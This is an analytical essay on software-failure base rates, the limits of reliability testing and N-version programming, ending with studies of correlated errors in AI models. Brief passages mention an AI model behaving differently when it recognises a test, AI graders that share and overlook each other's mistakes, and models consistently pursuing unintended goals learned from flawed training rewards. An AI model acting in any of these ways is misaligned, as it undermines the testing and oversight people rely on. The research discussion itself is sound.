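Some accidents fit neither category. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched and lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that the required software fix might affect a significant part of a fleet of about 6,000 aircraft.

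*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how radiation and software could combine to cause a failure. A single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor. Aircraft designers expect this and use several defences, including memory that corrects errors, software that stores three copies of critical values, and parallel computers that outvote a wrong result. An update to the software that controls the A320's elevators and ailerons apparently weakened this protection, and airlines had to return to the previous version. Daniels suspects the update added a function that the other computers did not cross-check. This is an informed guess, since the NTSB had not finished its investigation.

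The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also attributes the problem to a software update. In 2026 it replaced its emergency directive with one that offers airlines other ways to comply. A researcher could reasonably record the accident under hardware, because the particle strike was a random physical event, under software, because the missing protection is a design fault in every aircraft with that version, or under both. An accident rate for this fault should count only flights with the new version, not the A320's decades of earlier service.

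### Four accidents and four units of exposure

Even a complete list of accidents would not give a base rate, as trying to calculate one from the four main cases shows.

**Therac-25.** Eleven machines gave six known overdoses in about 19 months. If all eleven were in use throughout, that is about 18 machine-years, or one overdose every three machine-years. This exaggerates the rate, because the period runs from the first accident to the last and leaves out earlier safe use. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its two overdoses, or roughly one overdose for every 250 patients. Tyler was one of only two clinics known to have had more than one overdose, so its rate was probably higher than average. The rate per treatment was lower than the rate per patient, because radiotherapy patients usually return for many sessions.

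After its first flight, Ariane 5 had one loss in one launch. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss rate runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent, so it rules out very little. Another 99 launches without a loss would reduce the rate to 1 per cent, but they would not measure the risk from the original software, because ESA changed it after the accident.

**Knight Capital.** Knight's accident rate depends on how we count. The firm moved the counting code in 2005, so it traded for roughly 1,750 days (at about 250 a year) with the defective Power Peg on its servers and had one disaster. Power Peg ran on only one of those days, so the rate per day of use is one in one. If we instead count the firm's serious losses from automated trading, it had two in about ten months, or about one per hundred trading days, but few people would have examined the earlier loss if the larger one had not followed.

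The 737 MAX's MCAS software received a false sensor reading on three known flights, and two of them crashed. That is the crash rate after a sensor failure. The crash rate across all flights depends on how many flights the fleet made before it was grounded. Two crashes would be four per million flights if the total was 500,000, and eight per million if it was 250,000. For the A330 computers that failed in Taipei, the corresponding figure is one failure in more than 8.7 million flights, with no deaths.

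A forecaster cannot combine these results into one rate for control software, because the units differ and a lost rocket is not equivalent to a patient's death or a financial loss. Converting everything to hours would not help. Ariane 5 flew for about 40 seconds, which gives a rate of 90 lost rockets per hour of flight. The airliners would contribute nearly all the hours in a combined total, so the combined rate would effectively be the rate for one type of aircraft.

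MacKenzie faced the same difficulty with his count of 1,100 deaths. He had no totals for radiotherapy use, flight hours or hours people worked near robots. He also doubted that a combined rate would mean much even with those totals, because the risks of such different activities were "scarcely commensurable".

These four cases are also a biased sample. They are well known because they went badly wrong. A base rate would have to include the radiotherapy machines, rockets, trading systems and airliners whose software never caused an accident. Leaving them out makes control software look far more dangerous than it is.

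### Near misses, missing reports and hindsight

Counts of fatal accidents also leave out serious failures in which nobody died, which makes the record look too reassuring. In one such failure, in September 2004, a software fault at an air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, cut off all voice contact between controllers and aircraft. A timer had counted down to zero and shut the system down, and the back-up failed within a minute of taking over. According to a press report cited by the National Research Council, aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and only their onboard collision warning systems prevented a crash. The FAA already knew about the fault and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but staff had not done it.

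Many less dramatic accidents also go unrecorded. The FDA heard of only about 1 per cent of medical device failures in the 1980s. Hospitals were presumably more likely to report deaths than minor faults, so multiplying every count by 100 would not correct for this. MacKenzie thought accidents with automated factory equipment were the largest gap in his data. The fatal ones usually kill one person at a time, on the premises of an employer who may not want publicity. One British set of such accidents included 14 major injuries and 40 minor ones for every death.

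Even when an accident is recorded, whether it counts as a software accident depends on a judgment about its cause. MacKenzie quotes the safety specialist Martyn Thomas, who suggested that investigators are more than twice as likely to blame a pilot who died in the crash. Courts sometimes divide the responsibility. After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, killing 159 people, a jury held the maker of its flight management system 17 per cent responsible. A researcher counting deaths caused by software could include all 159, none of them, or a 17 per cent share, which is about 27.

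Leveson's warning about judging tests in hindsight also applies to Prokop's categories. The 40 per cent figure for missing code shows where a remedy was possible, but not how often engineers could have thought of it in time.

Some harm is so gradual that nobody recognises it as an accident. At a hospital in North Staffordshire, England, staff adjusted radiation doses by hand for one kind of cancer treatment, unaware that their planning software already made the same correction. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation between 1982 and 1991, and the hospital discovered the error only when it installed a new planning system. Many of these patients would have died of cancer anyway, so investigators could conclude only that the error had probably caused tens of deaths rather than hundreds.

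## Reliability theory: what testing can and cannot show

Anyone deciding whether a new system is safe enough to use would like to learn its failure rate from testing, because accident counts come too late. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how low a failure rate testing can establish. Both pairs concluded that this limit is several orders of magnitude above the most demanding targets.

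The target that engineers quote most often, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### From failure-free hours to a forecast

The best result a test can give is no failures. Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. This method starts with what an observer believes before the test (the prior) and updates that belief using the result.

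1. Assume that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT).
2. Choose a prior that adds almost no information. Littlewood and Strigini use a flat one, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible.
3. Multiply the prior by the chance of the observed result, and scale the answer so that the probabilities add up to one. The revised belief about λ has the density T·e^(−λT), so low rates are now more plausible than high ones.
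4. For any particular λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the revised belief gives ∫ e^(−λt) · T·e^(−λT) dλ, taken from zero to infinity, which equals T/(T + t).

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion, which would take about 114,000 years with one copy running.

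An airliner needs much more assurance than an even chance. From the density in step 3, the probability that the failure rate is below a target r is 1 − e^(−rT). After a billion failure-free hours, the probability that the rate is below one per billion hours is only 63 per cent. According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), showing that a program fails less than once in N hours takes about 3N failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6N for 99 per cent. For the aviation target, that means 3 billion hours (342,000 years) or 4.6 billion (525,000 years).

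By the same arithmetic, the 2,700 hours of use that AECL cited for the Therac-25 could at best have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate was below one in 900 hours. In its fault tree, AECL estimated the chance of selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. If that was the chance per treatment, confirming it would have taken 750 million treatments without an error.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic, because an observer usually knows something about how the developers worked. A more favourable prior gives a better forecast, but after a short test nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer gives a program a 46 per cent chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins, and raises that to 50 per cent after 1,000 failure-free hours.

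Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli use a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers can rarely afford more than ten, because fault-tolerant computers are so expensive.

Faster testing saves time for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. A flight control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time for the tester to skip.

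### Why fixing faults does not remove the limit

Most tests reveal failures, and programmers then fix the faults behind them. Reliability growth models use the lengthening intervals between failures to predict how reliable the program will become. These models can be accurate for modest reliability targets, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds between its 40th and 130th failures. That improvement of less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much total testing.

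Butler and Finelli extended such a trend to the failure rates required in aviation, using six programs from an earlier experiment. For one program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, and nobody could check that assumption.

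The slowdown occurs because faults differ enormously in how often they cause trouble. E. N. Adams published the best-known evidence in 1984, using problem reports from nine large IBM software products. Littlewood (2000) reproduces the figures in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how long each would take on average to appear. Faults in the most troublesome class each appeared about once every 19 months of running and made up roughly 1 per cent of faults or less. Those in the rarest class each appeared about once in 5,000 years and made up around a third of the faults in every product.

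Going by these figures, 0.7 per cent of the faults in the first product in the table caused about 42 per cent of its failures, while the rarest 34 per cent of faults caused less than 1 per cent. Testing tends to find the troublesome faults early. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years, or about 44 million hours, is harmless for most purposes. But if each failure were catastrophic, that one fault would produce a failure rate more than twenty times the aviation target. A program with a hundred such faults would fail about once in 50 years.

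Fixes can also introduce new faults, and there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the corrected program as a new one and count only the failure-free hours since the last change. The formula T/(T + t) then applies again, with T reset to zero.

### When the next hour differs from the last

Some engineers reject the idea of giving software a failure rate. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that a program's chance of failure is seldom constant, because it depends on its stored data and its surroundings. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020.

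They also object to adding up the running hours of different copies. A million copies running for an hour each provide a million hours of experience, but no evidence about what happens after the first hour. For example, any number of one-hour tests could have missed the Patriot battery's timing error, which grew the longer the system ran.

Ladkin and Littlewood defend the use of probability because nobody knows when an input that triggers a failure will arrive. However, they require that the mix of inputs in future use be identical to the mix in the test, and that testers detect every failure. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves differently would also violate the requirement that testing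 match use.

The condition about detection did not hold for the Therac-25. AECL denied that its machine had caused the first Yakima injury, so a log of the machine's safe hours would have included the treatment that burned the patient.

Daniels and Tudor are right that failure-free hours can create false confidence, but this strengthens the 1993 argument. If ideal testing would take hundreds of thousands of years to establish the target failure rate, testing under conditions that differ from real use can't establish it sooner. The two sides disagree more about what to rely on instead of testing. The aviation software standard DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software and relies on prescribed development practices. Littlewood and Strigini objected to an earlier edition because they thought regulators were demanding a very low failure rate but accepting evidence that could not demonstrate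 it.

### Expert judgement and formal proof

A company's record with earlier products is only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development method will succeed on its next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2), if it has succeeded on all n earlier projects and the observer had no opinion beforehand. After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its reliability target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has checked that the earlier products were reliable enough.

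Experts can combine such records with tests and inspections of the code, as they did for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection software shuts down the reactor in an emergency, so engineers expressed its reliability as the chance of failing when needed. The original requirement allowed at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. Regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review showed that the plant would still be safe enough, partly because it had a simpler back-up system. Later tests supported this weaker claim, and showing it with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

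Bishop and colleagues asked when this kind of retreat to a weaker claim is justified. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the expert should assume an overall failure probability of about 1.05 per cent. That is 21 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt.

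Testing quickly rules out the worst possibilities. After 50 failure-free demands, the cautious figure falls to 0.057 per cent, close to the expert's original one in 2,000 (0.05 per cent). It can never fall below 0.05 per cent unless the expert also gives some probability to the program having no faults.

The method makes an expert's doubts explicit, but it depends on the expert's honesty and skill. AECL, for example, would have entered its fault-tree numbers with great confidence. The method is most useful for modest reliability targets, because people are poor at judging very small probabilities.

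Engineers can use formal proof to show mathematically that a program meets its specification for all inputs, rather than testing a sample of them. Proofs can contain mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no practical application was yet simple and well understood enough for proof to give almost complete assurance. Better tools can reduce that problem, but proving that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is correct.

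Proof may be most valuable for a simple back-up. Littlewood considers a complex main system that fails on one demand in 10,000, with a back-up that engineers are 99 per cent sure is perfect. He assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect back-up fails whenever the main system does. If the back-up's imperfection is independent of the main system's failures, both fail on at most one demand in a million. This independence assumption is weaker than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently, which experiments have contradicted.

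### Does safety require such reliable software?

Aircraft are much safer than pre-flight testing can show. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that each airliner has 100 critical systems, each of which fails catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, roughly the lowest failure rate that testing can usually demonstrate. The world's airliners would then have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year, whereas the actual number was about 40, from all causes.

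Bishop's explanation is that most dangerous failures don't cause an accident, and that engineers can fix a fault once it appears. In his model, the expected number of accidents over a fleet's life is the number of dangerous faults times the chance that a dangerous failure causes an accident, divided by the chance that engineers fix the fault after any one failure.

For his aviation example, he assumes one dangerous fault, one accident per 1,000 dangerous failures and a one-in-ten chance that each attempted fix succeeds. If the airlines ground the fleet during every attempt, he expects ten dangerous failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles to 0.021, or about 1.3 per billion hours of use.

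Grounding the fleet makes the result independent of how often the software fails, so an overoptimistic test cannot invalidate it. The result also covers requirements errors if the number of faults includes them. But regulators do not accept this kind of argument, and the approach exposes the first passengers to more risk than later ones.

Bishop's result depends heavily on his assumption that one in 1,000 dangerous failures causes an accident. On the 737 MAX, two of the three known flights with a false MCAS reading crashed. At that rate, his formula would give nearly seven expected crashes instead of 0.01, and 0.67 even if a fix after the first failure were sure to work. The FAA also let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on its software, as in Bishop's version with delayed fixes. His argument is therefore most convincing where something outside the software reliably prevents harm, as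 the Therac-20's protective circuits did.

### The original argument twenty years later

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still considered their basic conclusion valid. Cheaper and faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether testers could recognise every wrong output. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for Sizewell B's.

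They also corrected a common misreading among other researchers, that they had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because the achievable figure depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developer can afford. If they were writing the paper again, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor is in each claim.

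They were most disappointed that engineers had collected so little evidence on which development practices work. For example, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Such records could have strengthened the prior beliefs that any claim of very high reliability has to depend on.

### What the tests left out in the four accidents

The statistical argument concerns failures too rare to appear in a feasible test. Testing can also miss a fault because no test includes the condition that triggers it, or because the specification that defines a correct result is wrong.

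| Case | What the tests left out | Why they missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | A particular correction completed within eight seconds | Rare in ordinary use, and absent if the tester typed slowly |
| Therac-25, second Yakima overdose | A "set" command just as the counter returned to zero | Too rare |
| Ariane 5 | The real inertial unit on the new rocket's trajectory | Absent, because the specification omitted the trajectory |
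| Knight Capital | Power Peg after the 2005 change, and the router with old code on one server | Absent |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A false sensor reading together with the alarms it causes | Absent, and the specification was wrong |

Ariane 5 would have failed in any realistic test, so rarity does not explain its loss. A single simulated flight with the real unit and the right trajectory would have exposed the fault. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and a single test order might have been enough to reveal the problem. Boeing might have needed several crews in a simulator, but not thousands, to learn how pilots react to a false reading with all its alarms.

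Even the Yakima fault was far more frequent than the failures that concerned Butler and Finelli. If each "set" command had a one-in-256 chance of triggering it, a tester would have needed about 770 commands for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the true chance was a tenth of that, the tester would have needed about 7,700, which is tedious but possible. The 1993 papers explain why testing could not have shown that these systems met a one-in-a-billion target, but not why the developers missed these particular faults.

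The Airbus A330 failure in Taipei fits the statistical argument better. If the fault appears about once in 8.7 million flights, a tester would need about 26 million flights to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

More testing helps when the triggering condition is rare but present in the tests. Each failure-free hour then lowers the plausible failure rate, and T/(T + t) gives a reasonable forecast. If the tests omit the condition, more of the same tests provide no evidence about how the software will handle it. For example, ten thousand more Ariane 4 flights would have increased confidence in the inertial unit without making it any safer on Ariane 5.

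If the specification is wrong, a test may not help even if it includes the condition that triggers the dangerous behaviour, because the tester can see that behaviour and record a pass when it matches the specification. An engineer who checked MCAS only against its detailed logic could have done this.

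## Experiments on how programs and AI models fail

Spare copies of a program share all its faults, but programs written by different people from the same specification might not. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program, all the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the A310's slats and flaps, the movable surfaces along the edges of its wings. Swedish railways used a similar pair of programs near Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the two disagreed.

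The benefit of using several versions depends on how often they fail on the same input. Researchers have measured this for programs since the 1980s and, more recently, for AI models. They can also ask an AI model the same question many times to see whether it repeats the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each worked alone to write the same small anti-missile program. The program read up to 100 radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults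 from every version.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs, which they thought might represent about 20 years of use. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the students' programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of the inputs.

To work out how many joint failures chance would produce, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate:

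1. Suppose program i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).
2. The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all 27 programs of pᵢ times the chance that the other 26 succeed.
3. The chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If the programs had failed independently, a million inputs would have produced about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The programs actually produced 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of the same inputs. If those two had been independent, they would probably never have failed together.

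### Shared mistakes and difficult inputs

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

A shared mistake sometimes caused few joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but more than one of these programs failed together only eight times.

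Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures. Some inputs are special cases that create difficulties in several parts of the solution, so programmers can get them wrong for different reasons. The researchers thought minor changes to how people develop the programs would do little to reduce such failures.

### The dispute over the experiment

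The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming and co-author of the fault taxonomy, and his former students. They objected that the experiment was a small class project with inadequate testing, and that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which teams of two wrote six versions of a flight control program. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

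In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Testing independence requires failure data, which the critics had not published. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for Knight and Leveson's anti-missile program, partly because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. Both experiments used students, but one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with none.

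The strongest support came from a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A NASA group led by David Eckhardt tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

The objection about size is harder to dismiss. The longest of the 27 programs had 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. Experiments of this kind can also disprove independence in moderately reliable programs, but can't establish it at the reliability that airliners need. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. That is more often than if their failures were independent, but a tester would need over 1,000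 years for a reasonable chance of seeing them fail together.

Majority voting still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a group of three with majority voting failed on about 40. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, a group of three would have failed on only about one in a million if the programs had failed independently.

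### The same task for AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI systems that write, run and correct code (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models from several companies, each with three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. They then tested the 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests on a million random inputs.

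More than half of the programs never failed, compared with fewer than a quarter of the students' programs in 1986. Shape of Code adds that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates, so the students may be a weak standard.

The programs again failed together more often than chance would explain, on 429 inputs compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The excess is smaller than in 1986, but one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for most of the joint failures expected by chance. The 13 Pascal programs, written by models from more than one company, had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected.

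Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs written by different models in different languages contained this mistake and often failed on exactly the same inputs.

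Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that N-version programming with AI agents is useful, because majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement comes from outvoting the one very bad program. Excluding that program, the average single program failed about 173 times. Voting can't correct the circle mistake if two of the three programs contain it.

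### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

A single programming task can't show how widely AI models share mistakes, so researchers have compared models' answers to thousands of exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. In one dataset, with 71 models and four options per question, they agreed 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

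Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and other similarities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a different measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

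Subtracting chance agreement matters because two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. If two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly and are otherwise independent, they give the same answer about 81 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, κ is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues also use the probabilities each model assigns to the options, when these are available. They did not establish why more capable models make more similar mistakes.

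Random guessing may be too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose 70 per cent of wrong answers go to one option, 20 per cent to another and 10 per cent to the third. Two models that choose wrong options independently in these proportions will pick the same one 54 per cent of the time, not far below the 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues observed.

Two later studies use stricter comparisons. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to a particular wrong answer, and counts only the agreement beyond that. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) keeps each model's distribution of wrong answers when calculating chance agreement. It finds signs that OpenAI and Anthropic models share errors, but this evidence comes from only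 46 questions, and the paper suggests that some apparent errors may come from flawed questions.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A study of why models resemble each other should account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. But deciding whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes requires knowing how often the two actually agree, because a shared wrong answer goes unnoticed whatever caused it. Knight and Leveson made the same point about programs in 1986.

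### What a second model adds

Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models tended to overstate their accuracy, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. They also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the choices had been independent, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have been rejected by all 20 employers. In the simulation, around 20 per cent were. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly with every employer.

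Voting between models can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

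Comparing models two at a time can also underestimate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 of the most capable models available. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than their pairwise correlations predicted. No method of choosing among their answers could have got those 16 right.

AI models can also make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three older models from different companies on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

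Some combinations of models are more diverse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models to judge which of two answers was better. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one, whose developer publishes its trained parameters. The frontier models were more accurate on this test, and a more diverse group did not always vote more accurately. Choosing a second model as a check can therefore mean accepting either many of the same mistakes or lower accuracy.

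### Consistent and varying errors

These studies compare different models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead asked whether one model makes the same mistake each time it attempts a task. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail through consistent pursuit of an aim its developers did not intend, a form of misalignment, or through erratic behaviour that serves no aim. They split error into two parts:

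error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers are right on average but vary.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and three models answer many times:

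| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of this calculation for probabilities, which separates the two parts in the same way.

In the summer of 2025, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance across attempts.

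Harder tasks need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning is associated with more incoherence. To test this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same science question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about as accurate. Software repair attempts that took more actions showed the same pattern. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong.

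Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but as incoherent or more so on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

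Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the forecast

Researchers can measure bias only where they know the right answer. Exam questions have one, and software repairs have tests that the code must pass. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but not how far they were from a correct answer. They acknowledge that their method provides little information about hidden or open-ended goals, yet such goals are central to the kind of misalignment they predict will be less common.

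Hägele and colleagues think the goals in their tasks were well specified. If developers reward the wrong behaviour during training, a more capable model may learn that behaviour very consistently. Hägele and colleagues worry that this bias would account for most of a model's errors as other errors shrink. Such bias would resemble a requirements error like the one in the 737 MAX's MCAS.

Incoherence is also a share of the error, so it can rise without erratic failures becoming more frequent. If an improved model's bias² falls from 4 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its incoherence rises from 50 to 67 per cent, even though its answers have become more consistent.

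Another objection is that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. An agent might lose track of an early instruction during a long task, act without looking for information it needs, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision could help in the first case but not necessarily in the others. Researchers could test such remedies separately, but a single incoherence score does not show which one would work.

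Rare but systematic behaviour can look like random variation too. Suppose a model does something harmful in one attempt out of ten. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so incoherence is 90 per cent. The score would be the same whether the harm was random or caused by a hidden condition that occurred in a tenth of the attempts. The Therac-25 fault in Tyler depended on how fast the operator typed, so it would have looked random to anyone who did not record typing speed.

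### Which errors repetition can remove

If the attempts are independent, averaging E of them leaves an error of bias² + variance/E. Averaging nine attempts reduces the error of the model that answers 7 or 13 from 9 to 1, but does not improve the model that always answers 13. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, using 320 answers to each science question. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers they averaged, and bias stayed the same.

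Errors that vary between attempts behave somewhat like random hardware failures, which spare parts can protect against. A second copy of the model doesn't help with errors that recur in every attempt, which behave like design faults. A different model helps only with the mistakes it doesn't share, so a system that uses models from several suppliers can still have a common-cause failure.

Repetition helps more on some tasks than on others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough numerical estimates. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. N answers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers, so thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1,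 and thirty from different models to about 1.65.

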